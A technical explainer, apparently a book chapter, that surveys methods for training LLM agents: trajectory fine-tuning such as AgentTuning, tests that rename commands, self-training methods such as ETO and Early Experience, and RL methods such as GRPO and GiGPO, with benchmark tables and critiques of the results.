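Fine-tuning can raise an agent's score on one task while lowering it on a related one. After training on HotpotQA alone, Llama-2-7B improved from 11.2 to 35.2 on Bamboogle, which has similar questions, but fell from 59.0 to 52.0 on StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions. Testing only on questions similar to the training data would have missed this drop.

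Training can also be too narrow in the tools it covers. Shen and colleagues' student learned one exact set of commands and result formats. When another program presented the same tools with a slightly different layout, the student could get stuck in loops, such as repeatedly checking an edit it had already made correctly. Before any large test, a few runs in the program users will run it in would catch this.

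## Fine-tuning for many kinds of task: AgentTuning

FireAct's models learned one kind of task, and training on HotpotQA made Llama-2-7B worse at yes/no questions. Zeng and colleagues wanted one model that could do many kinds of task, including some it had never practised, and still work as an ordinary chatbot. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a mix of everyday conversations and AgentInstruct, a dataset they built from successful attempts at tasks, mostly by GPT-4. They called the resulting models AgentLM.

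### Building AgentInstruct

AgentInstruct covers six environments from AgentBench, a set of agent tests: ALFWorld, WebShop, Mind2Web, a knowledge graph in which the agent looks up facts, a Linux terminal and a database.

The team first needed instructions, the tasks for GPT-4 to attempt. Four environments had training sets, but the other two needed new tasks:

- For the operating system, GPT-4 wrote the tasks and reference solutions. A second copy of GPT-4 then attempted each task, and the team kept the attempt if the two results agreed. If both copies made the same mistake, the wrong answer passed.
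- For the database, the team started from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with correct database queries. In some cases GPT-4 attempted the question and the team compared its result with that of the correct query. In others GPT-4 never attempted it. The team ran the correct query, used the output as the answer, and had GPT-4 write the thoughts that could have led there. BIRD covers only reading data, so GPT-4 also invented tasks that add, change or delete records.

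GPT-4 then attempted the tasks in ReAct style, usually with one solved example in its prompt. If it wrote a malformed action, the program chose the valid action with the most similar wording. Three identical outputs in a row counted as a failure. The team kept attempts that earned the full reward, or at least two thirds of it on Mind2Web.

| Environment | Source of instructions | Instructions | Trajectories kept | Share |
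|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Training set | 954 | 336 | 35.2% |
| WebShop | Training set | 1,485 | 351 | 23.6% |
| Mind2Web | Training set | 23,378 | 122 | 0.5% |
| Knowledge graph | Training set | 2,501 | 324 | 13.0% |
| Operating system | Written by GPT-4 | 647 | 195 | 30.1% |
| Database | Written by GPT-4 | 1,074 | 178 | 16.6% |
| Database | Derived from BIRD | 5,302 | 360 | 6.8% |
| Total | | 35,341 | 1,866 | 5.3% |

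The share of instructions that produced a trajectory for the dataset, 5.3%, is not GPT-4's success rate. Two thirds of the instructions came from Mind2Web, where ChatGPT made some of the attempts because the budget was too small to use GPT-4 throughout. Without Mind2Web the share is 14.6%, but that still isn't GPT-4's success rate. In the same paper, GPT-4 solved 78% of the ALFWorld test tasks, yet only 35% of the ALFWorld instructions produced a trajectory. In WebShop and the knowledge graph tasks, the filter also removed partly correct answers that earn credit in the benchmark.

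### Mixing in ordinary conversation

The general data came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The team used 57,096 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and 3,670 with GPT-4. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$J(\theta) = -\,\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{agent}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; (1-\eta)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{general}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

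where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the recorded reply, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that reply. (The paper omits the minus signs, which must be a slip.) The first term rewards the model for predicting GPT-4's actions and the second for predicting ordinary chatbot replies. The weight $\eta$ sets the balance.

Zeng and colleagues used $\eta = 0.2$, so a fifth of the training examples came from AgentInstruct. Because AgentInstruct is a small dataset, each of its trajectories still came up about eight times as often as the average conversation.

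AgentTuning chose 0.2 by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the 7B model and taking the one that did best on the held-out tasks. Because those tasks influenced the training recipe, they were not strictly held out, and the 7B model's held-out score is probably a little too high.

In *Enhancing the General Agent Capabilities of Low-Parameter LLMs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reused this objective to train 7B and 13B models with LoRA. They also kept the weight on agent data small because they saw agent ability fall when general ability did.

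### The 2023 results

Zeng and colleagues tested AgentLM on new tasks from the six training environments ("held-in") and on six benchmarks that contributed no training data ("held-out"). The table shows scores for four from each group, and each group's overall score across all six. MiniWoB++ consists of small browser tasks, and SciWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | AgentLM 7B | Llama 2 70B | AgentLM 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
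|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 2.0 | 84.0 | 6.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 | 78.0 |
| WebShop | 4.4 | 63.6 | 1.5 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 58.6 |
| Database | 0.3 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 | 15.0 | 33.7 |
| Operating system | 8.3 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| Held-in overall | 0.19 | 1.96 | 0.27 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 2.75 |
| MiniWoB++ | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.7 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| WebArena | 1.23 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 3.81 | 4.56 | 6.28 |
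| HotpotQA | 22.6 | 22.3 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| SciWorld | 5.9 | 13.7 | 7.9 | 20.8 | 21.2 | 36.4 |
| Held-out overall | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 2.13 |

The most striking result is on ALFWorld, where a 7B model went from 2% to 84% and passed GPT-4. A student trained only on its teacher's successes can outperform the teacher, as the calculation with actions A and B showed. But the test had only 50 tasks, so the lead over GPT-4 is three tasks. Six of the 50 also closely matched the training text. One asks the agent to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, and a training task differs only in asking it to heat the mug. Zeng and colleagues found no sign of leaked test data, and six tasks couldn't explain a jump of 82 points.

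The overall scores are harder to interpret. Each is an average of the model's benchmark results, with each result divided by a typical score for that benchmark, so a gain on a very hard benchmark counts for a lot. For the 70B model, a gain of 3 points on WebArena raised the overall score about nine times as much as a gain of 4 points on HotpotQA. More than a third of the model's overall rise from 0.51 to 1.40 came from MiniWoB++, where untuned Llama 2 70B scored 0.7% and the untuned 13B model scored 19.6%. The larger model probably did so much worse because it was failing at something basic, such as formatting its commands correctly.

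General ability changed little in the 7B and 70B models, whose overall scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, mathematics and conversation moved by 1%. The 13B model's overall score fell by 7%, and it did worse on all four tests. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 37.5% to 32.4%.

The team also trained a 7B model on all the trajectories, including the failures. It scored 1.34 on held-in tasks and 0.47 on held-out tasks, compared with 1.96 and 0.65 for the model trained on the filtered set. The unfiltered set was larger, so its failures must have done harm. Pi and colleagues found the opposite in 2026, when a student model did better with failures included, so the AgentTuning result doesn't settle whether to filter in general.

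### What the agent data adds on new tasks

Zeng and colleagues claimed that AgentTuning gives a model general agent abilities. Their own ablation, in which they trained on each kind of data separately, is the best test of this. These are the held-out scores:

| Training data | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 chat) | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| AgentInstruct only | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
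| Conversations only | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.40 |

After training on agent data alone, the two smaller models did far worse on new tasks than before fine-tuning. They did about as well when trained on conversations alone as when trained on both. The agent data clearly helped on new tasks only for the 70B model, and even there conversations alone produced more than half of the gain.

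Everyday conversations improve an agent, possibly because they make the model more cooperative. In a knowledge-graph example, untuned Llama 2 70B made a faulty function call, got an error message, and told the user to write the function instead of correcting its call. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agent skills may transfer only above a certain model size. This fits the table but rests on a single 70B model.

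They also sorted the failures on ALFWorld, WebShop and the knowledge graph by the first thing that went wrong. Untuned Llama 2 often issued invalid actions or repeated itself, and AgentLM did so much less. They concluded that fine-tuning activated an ability Llama 2 already had. But the same pattern would appear if the model had only learned which commands these environments accept. Zhou and colleagues likewise report that fine-tuning mainly reduced formatting errors and made-up output in small models.

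*Agent-FLAN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from FireAct's, provides direct evidence that models learn the format before the content. It tracked the loss during fine-tuning, which is lower when the model predicts the training text better. The loss on formatted text soon fell to 0.04, while the loss on content was still 0.54. These losses correspond roughly to giving each correct word fragment a 96% chance and a 58% chance, respectively.

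They responded by rewriting 90% of the trajectories as ordinary dialogue, with the user asking for the next step and then for its details, and leaving the other 10% in ReAct format. They also rebalanced the data and added examples of when not to use a tool. With the same amount of data, the 7B model's HotpotQA score rose from 25.4 to 28.5 and its SciWorld score from 16.8 to 20.0, though these gains can't all be credited to the rewriting.

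### Renaming the commands

A model that has learned what an action does should cope when the action is renamed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT?*, tested this on the released AgentLM models. They renamed the actions, kept a full description of each in the prompt, and left the tasks unchanged. In WebShop this affects only two actions, "search" and "click".

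| WebShop reward | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM 7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM 13B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM 70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

The synonym column is the fairer test, because GPT-5-mini also failed with meaningless names. Even with synonyms, all three AgentLM models lost almost all of their score, including the 70B model, which had the best evidence of general ability. GPT-3.5, which had no such fine-tuning, scored slightly higher than with the original names.

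WebShop was the worst case. On the database tasks, the two smaller AgentLM models did as well as before or better, but the 70B model fell from 42% to 2%. The ALFWorld results are hard to interpret. With the original names, AgentLM 7B scored only 5%, compared with 84% in 2023, while GPT-3.5 scored 45%, compared with 14% in 2023, so the two test set-ups must differ in some important way.

Gu and colleagues think that a model learns what commands mean when it sees a few commands in many examples, and memorises their names when it has to learn many commands from little data. WebShop has only two commands, so their number can't explain the failure there. The amount of data might, since AgentInstruct has only 351 WebShop trajectories, averaging under four turns. In the same study, Qwen3-8B trained on WebShop trajectories from another collection, AgentGym, scored 86.4 with the original names and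 80.4 with synonyms. It learned less on ALFWorld, where training raised its score with the original names from 46% to 51% but lowered its score with synonyms from 47% to 36.5%.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, found the same collapse. When they renamed "search" and "click" to "find" and "press", AgentLM 7B's WebShop reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5. They then retrained the model, without new rollouts, to imitate its own original behaviour with neutral labels, such as "function_01", in place of the names. An extra term in the loss penalised any difference between the model's choices under two sets of labels. The retrained model scored 76.0 with "find" and "press".

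The released model scored 75.7 before any retraining when a program translated the names into neutral labels throughout the prompt, so unfamiliar names don't always make it fail. The translation also covered earlier turns of the conversation, which may have given the model examples to copy. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped the names so that each suggested the other action, both versions scored zero.

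### Data from more environments

AgentTuning covers only six environments, and collecting trajectories in real environments is slow. Recent work either uses a language model to invent environments or combines existing datasets.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT models simulate the household as well as the agent, then checked the results by hand because the simulated household could contradict itself. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) also had a model simulate both the world and the agent, but on a much larger scale. GPT-4o received a short description of a person and invented a small world based on it, with places, objects, a goal and a list of commands, then generated the trajectory. Each trajectory had to include at least two mistakes that the agent went on to correct. During fine-tuning, the mistakes stayed in the context, but the model wasn't trained to produce them. Training on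 the mistakes as well lowered its ALFWorld score from 48.5% to 29.9%.

A Llama 3 8B model trained on 32,000 of these invented trajectories solved 44.8% of ALFWorld tasks without having seen ALFWorld, compared with 22.4% for the standard chat version of the model. Small changes to the wording of ALFWorld's commands did not hurt its performance. A model trained on Agent-FLAN's data, which includes ALFWorld, solved 67.2%, but dropped to 21.6% when "clean the mug with the sink" became "clean the mug using the sink". Training on invented environments seems to be a good way to keep a model from depending on one set of commands. The evidence that it improves general ability is weaker, because a 70B model trained the same way did not beat the standard chat model on any of five benchmarks.

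Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, took the second route and converted 13 public datasets, including AgentInstruct, into a common format that represents each trajectory as a series of actions (function calls, code or messages) and observations. A short script then translates each trajectory into the commands of the agent program the model will run in, so the model trains on the interface it will use. The collection has 1.3 million trajectories, but about a million come from a single dataset of tool-use instructions, whose trajectories average 1.3 turns. The team sampled from the large datasets so that none would dominate.

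They compared models trained on a sample of all 13 datasets with models trained on one:

| Test | Model | One dataset | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, operating system | Qwen3-8B | 21.5% (AgentInstruct) | 25.7% |
| WebArena | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% (web browsing) | 20.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Qwen3-8B | 11.0% (bug fixing) | 16.6% |
| GAIA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% (AgentInstruct) | 9.1% |

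Training on mixed data gave better results each time, but the first three rows are weak evidence of transfer to new tasks. In each of these rows, the mixture includes the single dataset it is compared with, along with other data for the same kind of work, and Song and colleagues did not keep the amount of training data equal.

GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, is closer to a new task. The untuned model scored 7.3%, or 12 of the 165 validation questions. After training on AgentInstruct alone, it got only one right, a drop similar to the one agent data alone caused in the small Llama models in 2023. Training on the mixed data prevented this drop but added little, with 15 right answers.

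### Signs of overfitting to the format

The quickest check is to rename the commands, update their descriptions and run the test again. Synonyms work best, because misleading names would make any model that reads them fail. Running the untuned model on the same test would show whether the new names make the task harder for both models.

An agent's logs can show the problem without a special test. In one of Gu and colleagues' WebShop runs, the agent wrote "click", was told that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press", and wrote "click" again. Counting commands that don't exist in the current environment will catch this. Checking the logs for objects that belong to another environment will also catch the problem. Fu and colleagues saw a model trained on ALFWorld look for drawers and countertops in SciWorld, which has neither.

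Offering the agent both the old and new names is a milder test, but it can miss a dependence on the old ones. On ALFWorld, AgentLM 13B chose the old names about 15 times as often as the new ones. On WebShop it chose both about equally often, yet its score fell sharply when only the new names were available.

Overfitting can also rise and then fall during training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentInstruct for eight passes through the data. On the database tasks, the score with the original names rose early, while the score with new names fell and recovered only later. A team that stops training when the ordinary test score looks good may therefore pick one of the more brittle versions of its model.

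A fine-tuned agent may also start using tools when a request doesn't need them. In the Agent-FLAN tests, Chen and colleagues gave models requests that needed only a plain reply and checked the responses for the wording of tool calls. On a scale of 0 to 100, where higher is better, untuned Llama 2 7B scored 78.7, AgentLM 7B scored 80.6, and FireAct's 7B model, which had trained only on search trajectories, scored 40.4. Agent-FLAN scored 89.1. Its training data included ordinary questions asked while tools were available, and requests for tools that the model didn't have.

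## Training on the agent's own attempts

A student model trained on recorded successes is weakest in situations that its teacher rarely got into. GPT-4 rarely opens the wrong product three times in a successful shopping task, but a small student may well do so, and its next action is then more likely to be wrong too. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), a paper about robots that learn by imitation, calls this problem by its standard name, compounding errors.

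### How small errors compound

If a student picks a wrong action at 2% of its steps, and any wrong action ruins the attempt, it completes a task of $T$ steps with probability $0.98^T$. If it can recover from four out of five mistakes, only 0.4% of its steps do lasting harm, and the probability rises to $0.996^T$.

| Steps in the task | Every mistake is fatal | Recovers from four in five |
|---|---|---|
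| 10 | 82% | 96% |
| 30 | 55% | 89% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% |

An ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 steps. At that length, recovering from mistakes more than doubles the student's success rate, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

The fixed error rate is a simplification. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed. It concludes that long attempts tend either to go fine or to go completely off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. We would expect this pattern if each mistake made the next more likely. Fu and colleagues also found that fine-tuned agents often stayed stuck in the same mistake for a long time.

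The methods below do without the expert on call that DAgger requires, and most of them need more live interaction than the one before.

### Repairing failed attempts: Re-ReST

In self-training, an agent attempts a set of training tasks and its developers fine-tune it on its successes. A weak agent has few successes, and most of them are on easy tasks. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-ReST*, added a second model, the reflector, to rescue some of the failures:

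1. The agent attempts each training task three times.
2. Its successes go into the training set.
3. The reflector reads each failed attempt and the feedback from the environment, such as the output of unit tests, and writes a corrected attempt. It gets one try.
4. If the corrected attempt passes the success check, it also goes into the training set.
5. The agent trains on both kinds of attempt.

The reflector starts from the same base model as the agent. Dou and colleagues first fine-tune it to turn failed attempts into successful ones, using tasks on which the agent has produced both. At test time the agent works without the reflector and needs no feedback. This avoids Huang and colleagues' objection to Reflexion, since only the training questions need reference answers.

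| Task | Model | Prompted | Self-training | Self-training with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 30.0% | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| ALFWorld | Llama-2-7B | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% |
| MBPP | CodeLlama-13B | 48.6% | 54.5% | 56.4% |

Repairs helped most on tasks where the agent had failed most often. They raised the share of usable samples from 11.2% to 48.0% on ALFWorld, and from 66.9% to 77.3% on the programming tasks in MBPP. On HotpotQA, both models improved, but only by 10 and 12 questions out of 500, which is within the noise.

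Sampling up to six attempts per HotpotQA question helped the agent solve more of the training questions, but still fewer than it solved when the reflector repaired failed attempts. Its test score also levelled off below Re-ReST's.

Examples from a stronger model still helped. Dou and colleagues also trained Llama-2-13B on 500 successful attempts by GPT-4, following FireAct's approach and using the same Wikipedia tool, and it scored 32.2%. It scored 29.6% when trained on 2,500 of its own successful attempts, including repaired ones. Training on both kinds of data gave the best result, 35.8%.

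Re-ReST doesn't fully address the problem shown in the table of compounding errors. Each training example pairs a task with a corrected attempt and leaves out the original mistake. The agent sees successful attempts at more tasks, but it gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

### Training on failures as well: ETO and NAT

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, kept the failures in the training data. Their method, ETO, has four steps:

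1. Fine-tune a student on expert trajectories, as FireAct and AgentTuning do.
2. Let the student attempt every training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert's attempt at the same task, and discard the pair if both earned the same reward.
4. Train the student to prefer the better attempt in each pair. Then repeat from step 2 with the improved student, if there is something to gain.

Step 4 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). If $e_w$ is the better trajectory, $e_l$ the worse one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the student before this stage, the loss for one pair is

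$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The loss falls when the better trajectory becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the starting student. Steps that the two trajectories share at the beginning contribute equally to both terms and cancel. Training therefore acts on the point where the attempts part, and on everything after it, including any sensible actions in the failed attempt.

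The table gives average rewards for Llama-2-7B, multiplied by 100. "Unfamiliar" means test tasks with variations that the training tasks didn't have.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert successes | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| The same, with the student's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
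| The same student, best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO with one attempt beat the fine-tuned student with ten, even though the best of the student's ten was chosen using the environment's reward. The clearest gain was 12 points on the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the gain was seven more tasks out of 134.

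On ALFWorld, training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a form of online reinforcement learning, made a working agent much worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to PPO's instability, which is worst when the only reward is success or failure at the end of the task. Later methods have done much better on the same benchmark, so this was a weakness of that training run and not of live practice in general.

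ETO needs an expert success for each task it learns from. In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that doesn't need to pair failures with successes, and they developed it further in *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-3.5 attempt each training question three times. On HotpotQA, the first round solved 41% of the questions, the second another 8% and the third another 4%. They estimate that even with an unlimited budget, more than 40% of the questions would remain unsolved, with no success to pair with the failures.

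NAT adds a sentence to each question, asking for a correct solution if the recorded attempt succeeded and an incorrect one if it failed. The student model then trains on all the attempts in the ordinary way. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and the recorded attempt multiplies 50, 60 and 12 together. The student learns this as an example of a wrong solution. After training, the prompt always asks for a correct solution.

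| Llama-2-7B | Successes only | Failures added, no label | Failures added, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four arithmetic tests | 51.0% | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| HotpotQA | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| StrategyQA | 55.4% | 62.4% | 65.8% |

The label is the new idea, but most of the gain came from simply adding the failed attempts. This agrees with the results of Pi and colleagues but not with AgentTuning's. Wang and colleagues think the amount and quality of the failed attempts explain the difference.

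The failed attempts in NAT's training data come from GPT-3.5, so the student never acts during training, and the data may not include its own typical mistakes. NAT therefore uses fewer resources than ETO but does less to address compounding errors.

### Learning from consequences without a reward: Early Experience

ETO needs a reward to decide which attempt was better, but many real environments don't supply one. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether each field was right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, instead train agents on what the environment does after they act.

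They start from expert trajectories. At each situation the expert was in, the agent proposes several actions of its own that differ from the expert's. The program carries out each one and records what follows, such as an error message or a new page. The agent can learn from these records in two ways:

- **Implicit world modelling.** The agent trains to predict the next observation from the current situation and the action. To book a flight, for example, it learns what the page shows after someone enters an invalid date. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's actions follows.
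- **Self-reflection.** The same model compares the result of the expert's action with the result of its own, and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. The agent then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate self-reflection with a WebShop request with a 20-dollar budget. The expert clicks on a blue shirt for 15 dollars, and the agent's alternative is a red one for 30. In the explanation, the red shirt matches the colour preference but exceeds the budget, while the blue one meets both the style and price requirements.

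The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. All the columns except the last row are success rates.

| Benchmark | Imitating the expert | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries with constraints) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (tasks on websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
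| Tau-Bench (customer service with tools) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use over several turns) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search tool, F1 score) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |

With two smaller models, both variants also beat imitation on all eight benchmarks. Self-reflection gained most on tasks where the agent has to satisfy several constraints at once, such as travel planning. World modelling did well where the environment reacts predictably, as in WebShop. On ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks, the 8B model's score rose from 63.3% to 78.1% with world modelling and to 72.7% with self-reflection. These gains were larger than those on familiar tasks.

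The live interaction seems essential to these gains. When the model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, its WebShop score fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues also tried DPO on the same data, treating the expert's action as the better one. The score reached 53.1% on WebShop and then collapsed within tens of training steps.

Early Experience can also reduce the number of expert demonstrations an agent needs. On WebShop, the agent did better with an eighth of the expert trajectories than plain imitation did with all of them, and on ALFWorld half were enough.

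Because the method uses no reward, it assumes that the expert's action is the better one. If the agent proposes many alternatives, some would also have led to success, and the explanation then gives reasons against a good action. Zhang and colleagues found that self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives, while world modelling kept improving with more. The agent also takes only one step away from the expert's path, so it learns what a wrong action leads to but doesn't practise recovering from it.

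### Online reinforcement learning: comparing rollouts with their group average

Online reinforcement learning lets the agent carry on after its mistakes and rewards it if it still succeeds. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method, and one update goes like this:

1. The current agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state.
2. The success signal gives each rollout a reward $R_i$.
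3. The program compares each reward with the group: $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. Researchers call $A_i$ the advantage.
4. Training makes every action in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and every action in a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the change in each probability keeps one update from altering the agent too much.
5. The updated agent produces new rollouts, and the old ones go in the bin.

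Suppose an agent tries four times to put a clean lettuce on the table and succeeds once. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Washes the lettuce and puts it on the table | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2. Never finds the lettuce | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3. Washes the lettuce and leaves it in the sink | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
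| 4. Puts an unwashed lettuce on the table | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

PPO trains an additional network to estimate how well the agent is likely to do from each situation. GRPO instead uses the average reward across a group of attempts at the same task, which saves memory and removes a component that can fail.

If all four rollouts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent with a 2% chance of solving a task would succeed at least once in only 15% of groups of eight rollouts. *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this cold-start problem critical and names unstable training as the other difficulty.

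A common remedy is to train the agent by imitation first. Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA from several starting points. The model without any fine-tuning trained unstably and had the lowest final performance on all three. Models that had gone through Early Experience finished higher than models that had only imitated the expert. It therefore makes more sense to treat learning from the teacher's successes and learning from the agent's own practice as successive stages of training than as alternatives.

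Dividing by the standard deviation also pushes the model hardest toward the rarest successes, which may have been luck. In a group of eight attempts, a single success gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of four successes gets 1. Feng and colleagues, whose method comes next, therefore also tried leaving out the division and found that this steadied training on some hard tasks.

### Credit for single steps: GiGPO

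Almost every action in rollout 3 of the lettuce example was right, yet training makes all the actions in it less likely, including washing the lettuce. GRPO gives the whole attempt a single score, which doesn't separate the good steps from the bad ones. The problem grows with the length of the attempt, and an ALFWorld attempt can involve more than 20,000 tokens.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents GiGPO, a method that groups the actions an agent took from the same state and compares how well things went afterwards. It uses existing rollouts, because trying several actions from every state would take far too many extra ones. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, partly because agents return to states they have already visited, so GiGPO can compare actions both across rollouts and within them.

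Their WebShop example has two rollouts that reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. In the other, it clicks "Next Page" and never finds the product. GiGPO scores an action by the reward that eventually followed, reduced by a factor $\gamma$ for each step in between. With $\gamma = 0.9$ (a value chosen for illustration) and a purchase one step after the correct click, the scores are:

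| Action on the results page | Steps until the reward | Score | Minus the average of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 1 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open the second item | 3 | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Next page | no reward | 0 | −0.54 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful rollout the same credit. GiGPO ranks the right click above the wrong one and puts both above the click that led nowhere. The wrong click still scores above average, so the ranking is only a rough guide to which actions were good.

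The method adds the two kinds of credit. *State2State* (2026), which uses GiGPO in some of its experiments, writes the sum as $A = A^E + \omega A^S$, where $A^E$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, $A^S$ is the advantage of the single step, and $\omega$ is the weight given to the step's advantage.

Feng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GiGPO improved on GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld and more than 9% on WebShop with the same number of rollouts, and its extra bookkeeping added less than 0.002% to the training time. In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) list the 7B model's scores after plain GRPO training as 76.4% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop, up from 14.5% and 7.8% before training.

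GiGPO depends on states that recur exactly, which are common in text games and simulated shops. In a conversation with a customer or on a changing website, two attempts may never reach the same state. A step group with only one action has an advantage of zero, so GiGPO then relies only on the score of the whole attempt.

### Training a model to write the lessons: SkillOS

Reinforcement learning can also improve the text that an agent learns from. ExpeL never tested whether its rules helped, but *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to maintain a collection of skills and rewards it when those skills help an agent with later tasks.

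The executor, the agent that does the tasks, stays frozen. A separate Qwen3-8B model, the curator, reads each finished trajectory and a verdict on whether it succeeded, and can insert, update or delete skills. Each skill is one text file. Before the next task, a keyword search picks the relevant skills for the executor.

For training, Ouyang and colleagues sort tasks into groups that need similar skills. The collection is empty at the start of each group, and the executor works through the tasks in order while the curator edits. The reward is

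$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{quality}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{short}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the executor's success rate on every task after the first, $r_{\text{valid}}$ the share of the curator's edits that run without error, $r_{\text{quality}}$ a larger model's rating of the skills, and $r_{\text{short}}$ a bonus for short skills. GRPO then compares eight complete passes through the same group.

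The table shows success rates on 140 ALFWorld tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Who curates the lessons | Executor: Qwen3-8B | Executor: Qwen3-32B | Executor: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no memory) | 47.9% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 55.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.1% | 59.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 50.7% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with SkillOS | 61.2% | 68.6% | 80.2% |

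The curator was trained only with the Qwen3-8B executor, but its skills also helped the two larger models. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro as a curator by more than 10 points when the executor was small, but the two curators were level when Gemini was the executor. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a strong model writes skills that a weak one can't use well. If so, having a frontier model write rules for a small agent, as ExpeL did, may work poorly.

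On WebShop, SkillOS raised the Qwen3-8B executor from 9.8% to 16.5% and the Gemini executor from 38.4% to 41.3%. The untrained Gemini curator raised the Gemini executor almost as much, to 41.0%.

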